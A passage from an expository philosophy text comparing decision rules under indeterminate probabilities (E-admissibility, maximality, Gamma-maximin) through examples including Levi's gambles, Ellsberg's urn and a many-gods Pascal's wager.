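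An option cannot have both a supporting prior and a randomised mixture of rivals with higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Under the supporting prior, no rival has a higher expected utility than the option, so no average of rivals does either. It is harder to see why an option must have one or the other.

In the example, for each prior in the credal set, A's advantage over C is $p(E) - 0.4$ and B's advantage over C is $0.6 - p(E)$. If the first is plotted horizontally and the second vertically, the point moves along a straight segment from $(-0.15, 0.35)$ to $(0.35, -0.15)$ as $p(E)$ goes from 0.25 to 0.75. A supporting prior for C would give a point in the lower left quarter of the graph, where neither advantage is positive. The segment never enters that quarter, so C has no supporting prior. Because the segment and the quarter are both convex, a straight line can separate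 them. Any line on which the two advantages add up to a fixed number between 0 and 0.2 will do here. Such a line gives the two advantages equal weight. Scaled to add up to 1, those weights are the chances of A and B in the lottery, which is therefore an even mixture of the two.

With more rivals the graph has more dimensions, but the argument is the same, and Schervish and colleagues prove the theorem with a separation of this kind. For a finite menu and a closed, convex credal set, the result also has a numerical form, which is an instance of the minimax theorem from game theory:

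$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{Y \in M} \bigl[EU_p(Y) - EU_p(X)\bigr] = \max_{m} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \bigl[EU_p(m) - EU_p(X)\bigr]$$

Here $m$ ranges over all mixtures of options on the menu. The left-hand side is the smallest amount, across all the priors, by which $X$ falls short of the best option. It is zero if $X$ has a supporting prior and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is the largest advantage over $X$ that any mixture can guarantee. For C both sides are 0.1, and for bet 5 both are 0.05.

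The formula also shows why the mixture never has to include an option that lacks a supporting prior. The lottery that guarantees the most gives a positive chance only to options that are best under the prior where the shortfall is smallest. For C, that prior has $p(E) = 0.5$, where A and B tie. For bet 5, it gives heads a chance of 0.4, where bets 2 and 3 tie.

The theorem depends on the credal set being convex. Suppose the set contains only two priors, with $p(E) = 0.25$ and $p(E) = 0.75$, and the menu has A, B and an option D that pays 0.6 for certain. B is best under the first prior and A under the second, each with an expected payoff of 0.75, so D has no supporting prior. Yet no mixture of A and B beats D under both priors, because it would have to give A a chance below 0.3 to beat D under the first and above 0.7 to beat it under the second. Adding the priors between these two would give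 D supporting priors, such as the one with $p(E) = 0.5$. Whether D is a reasonable choice therefore depends on whether Levi is right that credal sets should be convex.

The theorem also covers options that no prior at all would support. When the set contains every possible prior, it includes priors that are certain of a single state, so the mixture must have a higher expected payoff than the option in every state. The mixtures that beat C and bet 5 meet this condition. No mixture can meet it against bet 6, because bet 6 pays more on heads than any other bet.

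### When every mixture is on the menu

Suppose the menu contains every mixture of the basic options, and the credal set is closed and convex. If an option has no supporting prior, some mixture on the menu beats it under every prior, so the option is not maximal. Since every E-admissible option is maximal, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options. Walley proved this in his 1991 book, and Schervish and colleagues derive it again from their theorem.

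Under any prior, a mixture does no better than the best option in it, so adding mixtures doesn't change which of the basic options are E-admissible. A and B remain E-admissible and C remains excluded. But C, which was maximal before mixtures were added, no longer is. Someone applying E-admissibility to a list of basic options can therefore ignore mixtures, while someone applying maximality has to decide whether they are available.

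Some mixtures are E-admissible. Under a given prior, a mixture is best only if every option it might select is best, and Jansen and colleagues show how to build the full set of E-admissible mixtures from this fact. A and B tie for best when $p(E) = 0.5$, so every mixture of the two is E-admissible. But a mixture of two E-admissible options may not be E-admissible. Choosing between bets 1 and 2 by tossing a fair coin has an expected payoff of 2 whichever way the other coin lands. Bet 3 has an expected payoff of at least 2.28 under every prior in the set, so it always beats this mixture. To find all the E-admissible mixtures, Utkin and Augustin test whether groups of options share a supporting prior. Once a group fails, they can skip every larger group that contains it.

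Including all mixtures in the menu also makes every Gamma-maximin choice E-admissible, because Gamma-maximin choices are always maximal and every maximal option on such a menu has a supporting prior. Seidenfeld's result to this effect assumes a closed, convex credal set, a menu that includes the mixtures, and an option that attains the highest lower expectation. Such an option always exists when the mixtures are built from finitely many basic options.

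An example from Utkin and Augustin with three states illustrates this. One action has utilities of 6, 3 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, and the other has utilities of 2, 7 and 4. An expert judges that the expected state number is at most 2 and that state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3. The lower expectations of the two actions are 3 and 2. A lottery that takes the first action with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8 raises the lower expectation to about 3.79, and no other lottery does better. Its supporting prior gives the states probabilities of 0.4625, 0.2375 and 0.3. Under that prior, each action also has an expected utility of about 3.79, so neither action nor any mixture of them does better than the lottery.

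The Gamma-maximin ranking of the options still doesn't fit any prior. With A, B, C and all their mixtures on the menu, Gamma-maximin picks the even mixture of A and B, a choice supported by the prior with $p(E) = 0.5$. But it ranks the mixture first, C second, and A and B equal last, with lower expectations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Under the supporting prior, A and B are just as good as the mixture and better than C, and no other prior puts C above both A and B. The ranking also puts the mixture above both A and B, whereas a person who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to every option it might select.

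### Are the mixtures really available?

If people can always randomise, the dispute between maximality and E-admissibility loses most of its practical importance. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus include all mixtures. Levi replies that such menus are the exception. He adds that if every menu had to include all mixtures, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Economists and philosophers who infer preferences from pairwise choices would then have no such choices to observe.

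Levi's second point is effective against the claim that every menu includes all mixtures. It does less to show that mixtures are rare, because a person with two options and a coin may have more than two options, however they would describe the choice. For a mixture to be an option, the lottery's chances must be the same under every prior in the credal set, so the person can't let the choice depend on some other uncertain event instead. The person must also be free to let a lottery decide. A surgeon choosing whether to operate or wait may not be permitted to toss a coin. Finally, the person must be bound by the result. Someone who follows Gamma-maximin and tosses a coin between A and B will find, once it has landed on A, that C has a higher lower expectation than A. If C is still available, the rule requires them to switch, so the mixture was only an option if something prevents this.

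When no lottery between bets 2 and 3 is available, someone can accept Theorem 1 and still defend bet 5, because the theorem shows only that such a lottery would be better. Troffaes accordingly says only that we should "perhaps" not count bet 5 as optimal. The lack of a lottery can also be a problem for Gamma-maximin. In one of Levi's examples, each of two gambles pays $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, with the states reversed, and a third option pays nothing either way. Levi equates dollars with utility. An even mixture of the gambles is worth $5 in each state, and Gärdenfors and Sahlin, Walley and Levi would all prefer it to the third option. Without the mixture, Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule requires the person to choose the third option, which it would reject if they could toss a coin between the gambles.

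A mixture's payoff in each state is the weighted average of the payoffs of the options in it. A person who cannot toss a coin can get the same result by dividing their money between the options only if payoffs are linear, so that half the money produces half the payoff.

Suppose A and B are two research projects with the payoffs given earlier, and each would use the whole budget. The results of spending half the budget could differ greatly from case to case.

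| Payoff of a half-funded project, if its state occurs | Payoff of the split, in either state | How the split compares with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | worse than all three under every prior in the set |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | better than C under every prior, but never best |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | equal to the even lottery |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | best when $p(E)$ is between 0.3 and 0.7 |

If a project needs full funding to achieve anything, splitting wastes the money, while a lottery would still fund one project properly. If the first half of the money does most of the good, splitting is much better than a lottery. Even when dollars gained are proportional to dollars spent, utility may not be proportional to dollars. It therefore makes sense to treat the split as a further option with its own payoffs and run the test on it. By Theorem 1, a lottery beats C, but a split may not.

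### Degrees of E-admissibility

Without mixtures, E-admissibility and maximality can disagree by a little or a lot. Jansen and colleagues measure the disagreement by how far apart the priors that support a maximal option against its different rivals have to be. Their rule sets a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and permits an option if each rival can be matched with a prior in the credal set under which the option does at least as well as that rival, with no two of these priors further apart than $\varepsilon$. The rule is E-admissibility when $\varepsilon$ is zero, because a single prior must then support the option against every rival, and it becomes maximality when $\varepsilon$ is large enough. If the credal set represents a committee of experts, $\varepsilon$ limits how much the experts who back an option may disagree with one another.

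The distance between two priors here is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities they give to each state. With two states, this is twice the difference in $p(E)$. C's two bounds, 0.4 and 0.6, are 0.2 apart, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.4. The bounds for bet 5, 0.35 and 0.4125, are 0.0625 apart, so it passes at 0.125. The test takes one linear program per option, which searches for several priors at once, one for each rival, and requires them to be within the tolerance of each other.

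In their own example, $p(E)$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and the menu has A, B, C and a fourth option that pays 0.6 if E happens and 11/35, or about 0.31, if it does not. C and the fourth option both have a lower expectation of 0.4, so Gamma-maximin treats them as equally good, and neither has a supporting prior. Of the tolerances they try, the fourth option passes at 0.2, while C passes only at 0.6. They suggest this could be a reason to prefer the fourth option.

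C's result, however, depends on which other options are available. Without the fourth option, C would pass at 0.4. With it, C needs $p(E)$ to be at most 0.3 (here, exactly 0.3) to do as well as the fourth option, and still needs at least 0.6 to do as well as B. So an option that is never best can make C look further from E-admissible. It can't change the shortfall in expected utility from the minimax formula, which is 0.1 for C with or without the fourth option, because the best expected utility under each prior stays the same. But the shortfall depends on the units of utility, while the distance between priors does not. The shortfall is the better guide to how much expected utility a choice could lose, and the distance is the better guide to how much disagreement the choice relies on.

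Jansen and colleagues also measure how much the priors supporting an E-admissible option can differ. An option's maximal extent is the largest difference between any two of its supporting priors in the probability of a single state. In their example, A is best when $p(E)$ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and B when it is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the extents are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. They say one could argue on this basis that A is preferable.

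The maximal extent can mislead when there are more than two states, because a set of priors may be long in one direction and very thin in another. Their second measure, the uniform extent, addresses this. It is the largest amount by which you can raise or lower the probability of any one state, starting from a well-chosen supporting prior, and always still have a supporting prior. The other states share the opposite change equally. With two states it is half the maximal extent, 0.15 for A and 0.1 for B.

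With three states, the two measures can differ. In Kikuti's example, the supporting priors for plan 3, which always pays 5, form a narrow triangle. Its maximal extent is about 0.13, but its uniform extent is only about 0.024, and the best starting point gives the three states probabilities of roughly 0.31, 0.22 and 0.47. Every supporting prior for plan 3 gives state 1 a probability of at least 0.25. If evidence put that probability below 0.25, plan 3 would still be the Gamma-maximin choice but would have no supporting prior.

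## Should a rational choice need a supporting prior?

Levi holds that choosing an option without a supporting prior is irrational, whether or not the menu includes a lottery that beats it. He calls people who accept maximality "maximalists" and people who accept Gamma-maximin "maximiners". He thinks both groups give up a requirement that even someone with indeterminate probabilities should keep.

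### One change to the payoffs

Levi's main example has two versions. In both, exactly one of two states, H1 and H2, is true, and the credal set contains every prior. A person can choose gamble G1, gamble G2, or option R, which pays nothing in either state. In the favourable version each gamble wins 55 or loses 45, and in the unfavourable version each wins 45 or loses 55. In the table, $p$ is the probability of H1.

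| Version | Option | Payoff if H1 | Payoff if H2 | Expected utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | G1 | 55 | −45 | $100p - 45$ | $p$ is at least 0.5 |
| Favourable | G2 | −45 | 55 | $55 - 100p$ | $p$ is at most 0.5 |
| Favourable | R | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Unfavourable | G1 | 45 | −55 | $100p - 55$ | $p$ is at least 0.55 |
| Unfavourable | G2 | −55 | 45 | $45 - 100p$ | $p$ is at most 0.45 |
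| Unfavourable | R | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p$ is from 0.45 to 0.55 |

E-admissibility forbids R in the favourable version and permits it in the unfavourable one. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, and Gamma-maximin picks R in both.

Levi objects that maximality discards information. It considers only whether the priors all agree, for each pair of options, on which is better. Here they disagree about every pair in both versions, so maximality treats the versions alike. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, and maximality in effect treats all six as open, because no agreed comparison excludes any. But the priors generate only four of the six in each version. No prior ranks R top in the favourable version, and none ranks it bottom in the unfavourable one.

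A maximalist can accept all this and deny that the lost information should affect the choice. However, maximality does distinguish the versions if a fair coin toss between G1 and G2 is also an option. The toss is worth 5 in the favourable version, so R is excluded, but −5 in the unfavourable one. The question is whether the toss should still count against R when it is not available.

### The analogy with belief

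Levi also argues by analogy that a person with indeterminate probabilities should never judge an option admissible if no permissible prior makes it best. He compares doing so to judging a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

The analogy works best if choosing an option means asserting that it is the best one. Someone who chose R in the favourable version would then be asserting something that every prior in their credal set rules out. But on Levi's account, a person who takes G1 is not committed to judging it the best option overall. He also says that R is not inferior to the gambles, since the three options are not comparable in expected value. A person could therefore choose R without asserting anything they have ruled out.

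On a weaker reading, an option is admissible if the person has not ruled out that it is best. R fails this test in the favourable version. But the test is very close to E-admissibility itself, and a maximalist would instead call an option admissible if the person has not judged it worse than any particular rival. Nothing about belief in general favours one test over the other, so the analogy illustrates Levi's rule more than it supports it.

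### Does rejecting an option require naming a better one?

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Hans Herzberger defend choosing maximal options when preferences are incomplete for any reason, not only because of a credal set. The argument starts from the distinction between optimal and maximal options, which Bradley (2015) sets out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option is better. If a person cannot compare two options, neither is optimal, and a rule that required optimality would leave them with nothing to choose. A finite menu always has at least one maximal option, provided the person's preferences do not form a cycle.

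Walley applies this standard to expected utility, and his interpretation of lower expectations gives another reason for it. He treats an option's lower expectation as the upper limit on what a person would pay for it. One option then beats another if the person would pay something to exchange the second for the first. In the favourable version, someone who holds R would not pay to exchange it for either G1, which might have an expected utility of −45, or G2. On this view, they therefore have no reason to reject R.

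Walley's assumption that menus include every lottery would remove most of his disagreement with Levi. But Schervish and colleagues point out that maximality and E-admissibility can still differ if the credal set is open.

De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, interpret rejection differently. For them, rejecting an option from a menu means holding that at least one of the others is better, without necessarily saying which. In the favourable version, all the priors agree that G1 or G2 is better than R, but neither is better than R under every prior. Levi and the maximalist therefore disagree about whether the "or" statement is enough to reject R. Levi needs it to be enough, whereas the maximalist requires a particular option that every prior ranks above R.

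The "or" statement here is about expected utility, and it is stronger than the claim that one of the gambles will turn out to have been the better choice. The weaker claim is also true in the unfavourable version, because in each state one of the gambles wins 45, and nobody thinks that this alone makes it irrational to refuse both.

### Consistency between menus

We can also compare the rules by asking how their choices should change when the menu of options changes. Sen's properties alpha, beta and gamma are conditions of this kind, and Bradley adds several others. They are easiest to see with three options when $p(E)$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Option A pays 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, B pays 0 if E occurs and 1 otherwise, and C pays 0.4 for certain.

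**Alpha** requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed from the menu. In Bradley's example of a violation, a diner orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that there is no fish, and switches to steak. All three rules satisfy alpha. Under E-admissibility, for instance, a prior that supports an option still supports it when there are fewer alternatives.

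**Beta** is the condition that if two options are both permissible, adding options to the menu never excludes just one of them. Suppose the menu is A and B, and we add an option that pays 0.1 more than A in each state. E-admissibility and maximality then exclude A but still permit B, which is best when $p(E)$ is at most 0.45. Gamma-maximin, which ranked A and B equally, excludes both.

**Gamma** is the condition that an option permissible on each of two menus is also permissible on the menu that combines them. The name has no connection with Gamma-maximin. E-admissibility violates gamma in the example with A, B and C, since it permits C on a menu of A and C and on a menu of B and C, but not when all three are available. Maximality always satisfies gamma, because if nothing on either menu beats an option, nothing on the combined menu does.

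Under **independence**, giving every option the same chance of being replaced by the same further option does not change which options are permissible. Gamma-maximin ranks C above A. Suppose that after the person chooses, someone tosses a fair coin, and the person gets B instead if it lands tails. Choosing A now has an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state. Choosing C has an expected payoff of 0.2 if E happens and 0.7 if not, so its lower expectation is 0.325. Gamma-maximin now ranks A above C, even though the choice matters only if the coin lands heads. E-admissibility and maximality compare options under one prior at a time, and the coin halves each difference in expected payoff, so the same options stay permissible.

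Under the **mixing** condition, a permissible option stays permissible when all lotteries over the menu become available. Maximality and Gamma-maximin both violate this condition. They permit C from the original menu, but not once lotteries are added, because an even lottery over A and B beats it.

**Convexity** requires that a lottery over permissible options be permissible if it is on the menu. E-admissibility and maximality violate this in the earlier example of six bets on a coin, where they permit bets 1 and 2 but exclude an even lottery over them because bet 3 always beats it. Gamma-maximin satisfies convexity because a lottery's lower expectation is never below the average of the lower expectations of the options in it.

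| Condition | E-admissibility | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | yes | yes | yes |
| Beta | no | no | yes |
| Gamma | no | yes | yes |
| Independence | yes | yes | no |
| Mixing | yes | no | no |
| Convexity | no | no | yes |

These entries assume finite menus and a closed, convex credal set. Maximising expected utility under a single prior satisfies all six conditions, but each of the three rules fails at least one.

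Levi mentions another property, delta, which requires that if two options are permissible together, neither becomes the only permissible option when the menu grows. E-admissibility satisfies delta on finite menus, although Levi says otherwise. If X were the only E-admissible option on the larger menu, X would be strictly better than Y under every prior, so Y could not have been E-admissible on the smaller menu, which also contains X.

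### Bradley's case for maximality

Bradley bases his argument on gamma, a condition he calls union consistency. If you would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, you should be willing to choose steak when all three are available. E-admissibility gives more definite advice than maximality, but in his view it violates this intuitive condition for too little gain.

Bradley illustrates the second complaint with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays slightly more than 1, say 1.01, if the next ten tosses all land heads, and a tiny amount, say 0.01, otherwise. If the coin is fair, the single-toss bet is worth 0.5 and the ten-toss bet about 0.011. He regrets that maximality still permits the ten-toss bet. But E-admissibility permits it too, because it is the better bet if the chance of heads is below 1 percent or above about 99.9 percent. Gamma-maximin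 even requires it, since its lower expectation is 0.01 and the other bet's is 0. A supporting prior can therefore be a very weak reason to choose a bet. Much of this problem comes from admitting such extreme priors, though. If the chance of heads must lie between 5 and 95 percent, all three rules reject the ten-toss bet.

Bradley treats maximality as only a necessary condition for reasonable choice. It is reasonable to reject any option that is not maximal, but some maximal options may be unreasonable too. This position is more modest than Walley's, but it requires Bradley to show that E-admissibility is mistaken in the further options it excludes. His evidence is that E-admissibility violates gamma.

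C is permissible against A and against B because of different priors. When the menus are combined, C faces a new objection, because under every prior either A or B does better. Gamma leaves no room for objections that depend on two rivals together, so how strong this evidence seems depends on whether one already thinks that rejecting C requires a single better option. Someone who does will find gamma obvious, but someone who agrees with Levi will not. Levi says that violations of gamma make sense when probabilities are indeterminate, since an option needs only one permissible prior, and that prior can differ from menu to menu.

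Bradley is willing to give up beta for a similar reason. He thinks beta is plausible only if a single scale measures how good the options are, and he borrows an example from the economist Robert Sugden. One racing car is faster and wins head to head, while another is more manoeuvrable and wins when there are other cars on the track. This example violates alpha, not beta, because the manoeuvrable car wins the crowded race but loses when only the two cars compete. If how well an option does can depend on which other options are available, it is unclear why alpha and gamma should be safer than beta.

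Mixing is the condition that favours E-admissibility, and Bradley rejects it. He asks why it should matter, when someone is choosing from one menu, that an option would be unfit for choice on a larger one. The question is important because Mixing is all that separates E-admissibility from maximality. Suppose a rule satisfies Mixing and permits only maximal options. Any option it permits must remain permissible when all lotteries over the options are added, so that option must be maximal on the larger menu. By the theorem of Schervish and colleagues, the option then has a supporting prior. The rule therefore permits only E-admissible options. De Bock proves a more general result of this kind in *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), starting from conditions on choices, without assuming a credal set.

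Bradley's question is a good objection to most arguments that appeal to unavailable options. A job offer isn't bad because a better job has already gone to someone else. But a lottery over the menu only adds a way of selecting from it. Under any given prior, the lottery can be better than C only if A or B is better than C. So if a lottery beats C under every prior, that is a fact about A, B and C, even if no lottery is available. This answers the complaint that Mixing brings in irrelevant alternatives. It won't persuade someone who thinks C should be rejected only if one particular option is better under every prior. Mixing assumes what they deny, just as gamma assumes what Levi denies.

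### Paying for an irrelevant coin toss

De Bock and de Cooman examine a different premise, due to Seidenfeld, that does not involve priors or lotteries over the whole menu. The premise is that if two events are independent, it is unreasonable to pay to make the choice between two gambles on one event depend on whether the other occurs. In their example, a patient in Brussels has two possible treatments, whose results depend on her medical condition. It would be odd to pay for a report on the weather at the South Pole and choose the treatment based on it.

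Levi's favourable gambles test all three rules. Suppose a person can choose G1, G2 or a paid toss, in which they pay a fee and a fair coin selects the gamble. Under every prior, the paid toss has an expected utility of 5 minus the fee, while the better of G1 and G2 has at least 5. No prior supports the paid toss, so E-admissibility forbids it at any fee. Maximality permits it at any fee up to 50, because even at 50 its expected utility is −45, no lower than that of either gamble under its worst prior. Gamma-maximin requires the person to choose it at any fee below 50.

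De Bock and de Cooman prove that, under some technical conditions, Seidenfeld's premise implies E-admissibility. The person only has to recognise some event that is irrelevant to the matter at hand and that they would bet for or against at some odds, however long. In their example, the event is the toss of a coin in Ghent and the matter at hand is what Seidenfeld will have for breakfast. Anyone who accepts the premise for the coin and the breakfast must use E-admissibility for choices that depend only on the breakfast, although the set of priors need not be convex.

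The reason is similar to the one for G1 and G2. Suppose a rule rejects an option only if a single rival beats it under several priors at once, and two of those priors disagree about the breakfast. Then there are two bets on the breakfast such that each prior favours a different one. If the fee is small enough, neither bet beats the paid toss under both priors, so the rule permits the toss. To forbid the toss in every case, the rule has to evaluate the whole menu under one prior at a time.

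At least one of the two authors doubts the premise. If a person cannot compare two gambles, why must they regard the paid toss as worse than one of them? A maximalist can make this objection, which again demands a particular better option. But the premise has an appeal that Mixing lacks, because whichever gamble the coin selects, the person could have had it for free. A defender of paying has to say what the fee buys, and the only candidate is the evenness of the expected payoff across the two states.

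### Caution and guarantees

Maximality only permits someone to choose R or C, whereas Gamma-maximin requires it. One defence of Gamma-maximin appeals to an explicit principle of caution, under which someone should prefer a sure payoff unless every prior makes the uncertain option at least as good. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, reports that Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues derived Gamma-maximin partly from such a principle in 2008. The principle favours R over G1 and over G2 in both of Levi's versions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's earlier defence relied on a preference for hedging, meaning that someone who finds two options equally good should find a lottery over them at least as good as either.

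Critics often call Gamma-maximin paranoid because it evaluates each option by the prior least favourable to it. Nehring thinks this misdescribes the chooser, who does not believe the worst prior and whose opinions are still represented by the whole credal set. He thinks a fair criticism has to be about the choices, and he objects that they can depend entirely on one prior at the edge of the set, which is a one-sided response to a range of opinion.

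A second defence of Gamma-maximin is that it provides a guarantee. R has an expected utility of 0 under every prior, whereas G1 guarantees only −45. Statisticians such as Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid study the rule as a game against an opponent who selects the prior. In the favourable version, if the opponent selects the prior after seeing the choice, R is the best the person can do without a lottery. If the opponent has to go first and the person sees the prior, the person can always get an expected utility of at least 5 by choosing something other than R. The case for R therefore depends on guarding against a prior that adapts to the choice. Under act-state independence, the probabilities of the states do not depend on the choice, so the opponent can only be a device for finding the best guarantee, and the defender still has to explain why that guarantee should determine the choice.

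Walley permits Gamma-maximin without requiring it, but he worried that someone using it who is offered a choice between R and G1, and separately between R and G2, could choose R both times and end up with nothing. Taking both gambles would have gained them 10 for certain. Levi does not share this worry. He argues that a person who expects both offers should consider them together, and that a person who does not expect the second has nothing to worry about when facing the first.

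A rule can pick R without being cautious about the worst expectation. Bradley describes one that minimises regret, the largest amount by which an option could fall short of the best one under any prior. With the favourable gambles, the regret is 100 for G1 and G2 but 55 for R, so the rule picks R. On a menu of G1 and R, it picks G1, whose regret falls to 45. The rule therefore violates alpha, and whether it picks R depends on what else is available.

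### Robust choice and the menu

Nehring thinks some dependence on the menu is right. In his view, the proper response to conflicting priors is robustness, by which he means avoiding arbitrary and one-sided reliance on any of them. He develops the idea with a version of Pascal's wager that has many jealous gods.

| Way of life | If the god of this faith exists | If another god exists | If no god exists |
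|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | −10 | 0 |
| A particular faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |

Blaise is completely ignorant about which god exists, if any, and regards every prior as permissible. Each faith has a supporting prior, one that gives its god a probability of at least 0.05 and no other god a higher one. E-admissibility therefore permits any of the faiths, and the secular life too. Blaise has no more reason to pick one faith than another, so he considers choosing at random. With 25 faiths, this has an expected payoff of −10.2 if some god exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than the secular life either way. Nehring concludes that Blaise should live a secular life. If he picked a single faith, he would be acting on a hope for one god when he has just as much reason to hope for each of the other 24.

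The argument uses Convexity, from the table above, and Symmetry, which requires treating options alike when the payoffs and the credal set do not distinguish them. Nehring also assumes, though Levi denies, that every lottery over the menu is available, at least in the chooser's mind. From these assumptions and a weak form of maximality, he proves that the same prior supports every choice a robust person may make from a menu, and that this prior has all the symmetries of the problem.

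Nehring's result supports Levi's view that his two versions call for different choices. The symmetric prior gives H1 a probability of 0.5, which makes R worse than the gambles in the favourable version and better than them in the unfavourable one. A robust chooser would toss a coin between G1 and G2 in the favourable version and choose R in the unfavourable version. Nehring is stricter than Levi, however, because E-admissibility also permits G1 and G2 in the unfavourable version.

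However, his supporting priors change with the menu and are not beliefs. Suppose someone who is completely ignorant of tomorrow's weather must announce probabilities, under a scoring rule that makes it best to announce whatever prior they are using. If the possibilities are "rain" and "no rain", they give rain a probability of 1/2 by symmetry. If the possibilities are "rain", "snow" and "dry", they give it 1/3. Each announcement has a supporting prior, but no single prior supports both.

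The preference between two options can even reverse. Nehring compares a sure payoff of 0 with a gamble that pays 3 in state 1 and −2 in state 2 or 3, again with every prior permissible and all lotteries available.

- Add two similar gambles, one that pays 3 only in state 2 and one that pays 3 only in state 3. An even lottery over the three gambles has an expected payoff of −1/3 in every state, so the robust choice is 0 for certain.
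- Add instead a riskier gamble that pays 5 in state 1 and −5 in the others. Now subtract the original gamble's payoffs from all three options, which by a version of Independence should not affect the choice. The options become −3 or 2, 0 for certain, and 2 or −3. The outer two are mirror images, and an even lottery over them loses 0.5 in each state, so the robust choice is the middle option, which is the original gamble.

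(Nehring misprints the payoffs to subtract as 3, −2 and −3. The last should be −2.)

This violates the usual requirement that someone who chooses one option over another should not reverse the choice when both are still available. Nehring replies that the requirement is appropriate when choosing an option means judging it better. His chooser has already made all such judgements and is now looking for the option with the most even support given the alternatives. That support can change when the alternatives do. For instance, if a government banned all faiths but one, the argument from symmetry would no longer count against that faith. A defender of E-admissibility can say something similar about C, which has support against A and against B separately but not against both together. Bradley's appeal to gamma depends on the opposite assumption, that whether an option is fit to choose does not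 depend on how its rivals combine.

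## What decides when several options are permitted?

When the options are A, B and C, E-admissibility rules out only C, and maximality rules out none of them. A person who follows either rule therefore needs another way to choose among the remaining options. Levi proposes a secondary criterion that applies only to the options that pass the first test. The one he discusses most is security.

### Security as a second step

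Under Levi's procedure, the person first discards every option that has no supporting prior. They then pick the remaining option with the highest security level, which Levi takes here to be its lower expectation. Of the six bets on a coin, only bets 1, 2 and 3 have supporting priors. Their lower expectations are 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28, so the person takes bet 3. Gamma-maximin selects bet 5, which has a slightly higher lower expectation but which Levi's procedure discards because it has no supporting prior.

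A maximalist can also add security as a second step, as Walley allows. The result is Gamma-maximin, because the option with the highest lower expectation is always maximal, so the first step never removes it. When the first step is E-admissibility, the result can depend on which other options are available. The last column below shows what an observer would conclude about $p(E)$ if they assumed the person had a single prior.

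| Menu | Left after the first step | Lower expectations | Choice | Observer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | A, C | 0.25, 0.4 | C | at most 0.4 |
| B, C | B, C | 0.25, 0.4 | C | at least 0.6 |
| A, B, C | A, B | 0.25, 0.25 | A or B | at least 0.5 if A, at most 0.5 if B |

Suppose the person takes C when the menu is A and C, but takes A when B is added. The observer infers that $p(E)$ is at most 0.4 from the first choice and at least 0.5 from the second. But adding B gives no evidence about E, and the person's credal set has not changed. The procedure permits A from the larger menu but forbids it from the smaller one, which violates property alpha.

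Bradley gives a case in which the second step leaves no tie. A coin may have any bias. One bet pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 3 either way. Both have supporting priors, and the person chooses the sure 3 because it has the higher security. A third bet then becomes available, which loses 1 on heads and pays 8 on tails. The sure 3 no longer has a supporting prior, because at any bias one of the other two bets has an expected value of at least 4.2. Of those two, the bet on heads has the higher security, so the person switches to it from the sure 3 because of a bet they don't take. An observer inferring a prior from each choice would put the chance of heads at 0.3 or less before the third bet was added and at 0.42 or more afterwards.

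Bradley counts this against Levi's procedure. Levi replies that such reversals should be expected when probabilities are indeterminate, because the person has no single ranking of the options for their choices to reveal. This reply explains why the choices need not fit a ranking, but the procedure also has an abrupt threshold. When A and B are available, it forbids C if C pays 0.49 but requires C if C pays 0.5, because C then has a supporting prior and security selects it.

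### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Let the probability of black, $b$, range from 0 to 2/3, and let each prize be worth 1.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
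| Black | $b$ | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $1 - b$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each usual choice has supporting priors, but only $b = 1/3$ supports both. Under that prior the two bets in each pair tie, so no prior fits both strict preferences. Raising the prize for the two less popular bets by one percent leaves no prior that supports both choices, because the first requires $b$ to be at most 0.330 and the second requires it to be at least 0.340.

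E-admissibility permits both bets in each pair, so it allows the usual pattern of choices but doesn't explain why that pattern is usual. Security does explain it, because red has a higher lower expectation than black, and "black or yellow" has a higher lower expectation than "red or yellow". Someone who chose between the permitted bets by upper expectation would make the opposite choice in each pair.

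Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the urn supports maximality because maximality permits strictly preferring the usual bet in both pairs, whereas E-admissibility does not. But each choice is between two bets, and he accepts that the two rules agree when there are only two options. On his definition, a maximalist strictly prefers one bet to another only if every prior favours it, and the priors don't all favour the usual bet in either pair. Both rules permit the usual choices, but neither produces the strict preferences without a secondary criterion.

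The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele (2007) with the point that a credal set justifies the usual pattern only if the person's probabilities are indeterminate in Levi's sense, not merely imprecise. It also reports two reasons for caution about the evidence. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than psychologists and economists generally assume. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein also suggest that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of manipulating the odds, as they often should in ordinary life. On their account, a person with a single prior and that suspicion could choose in the same way.

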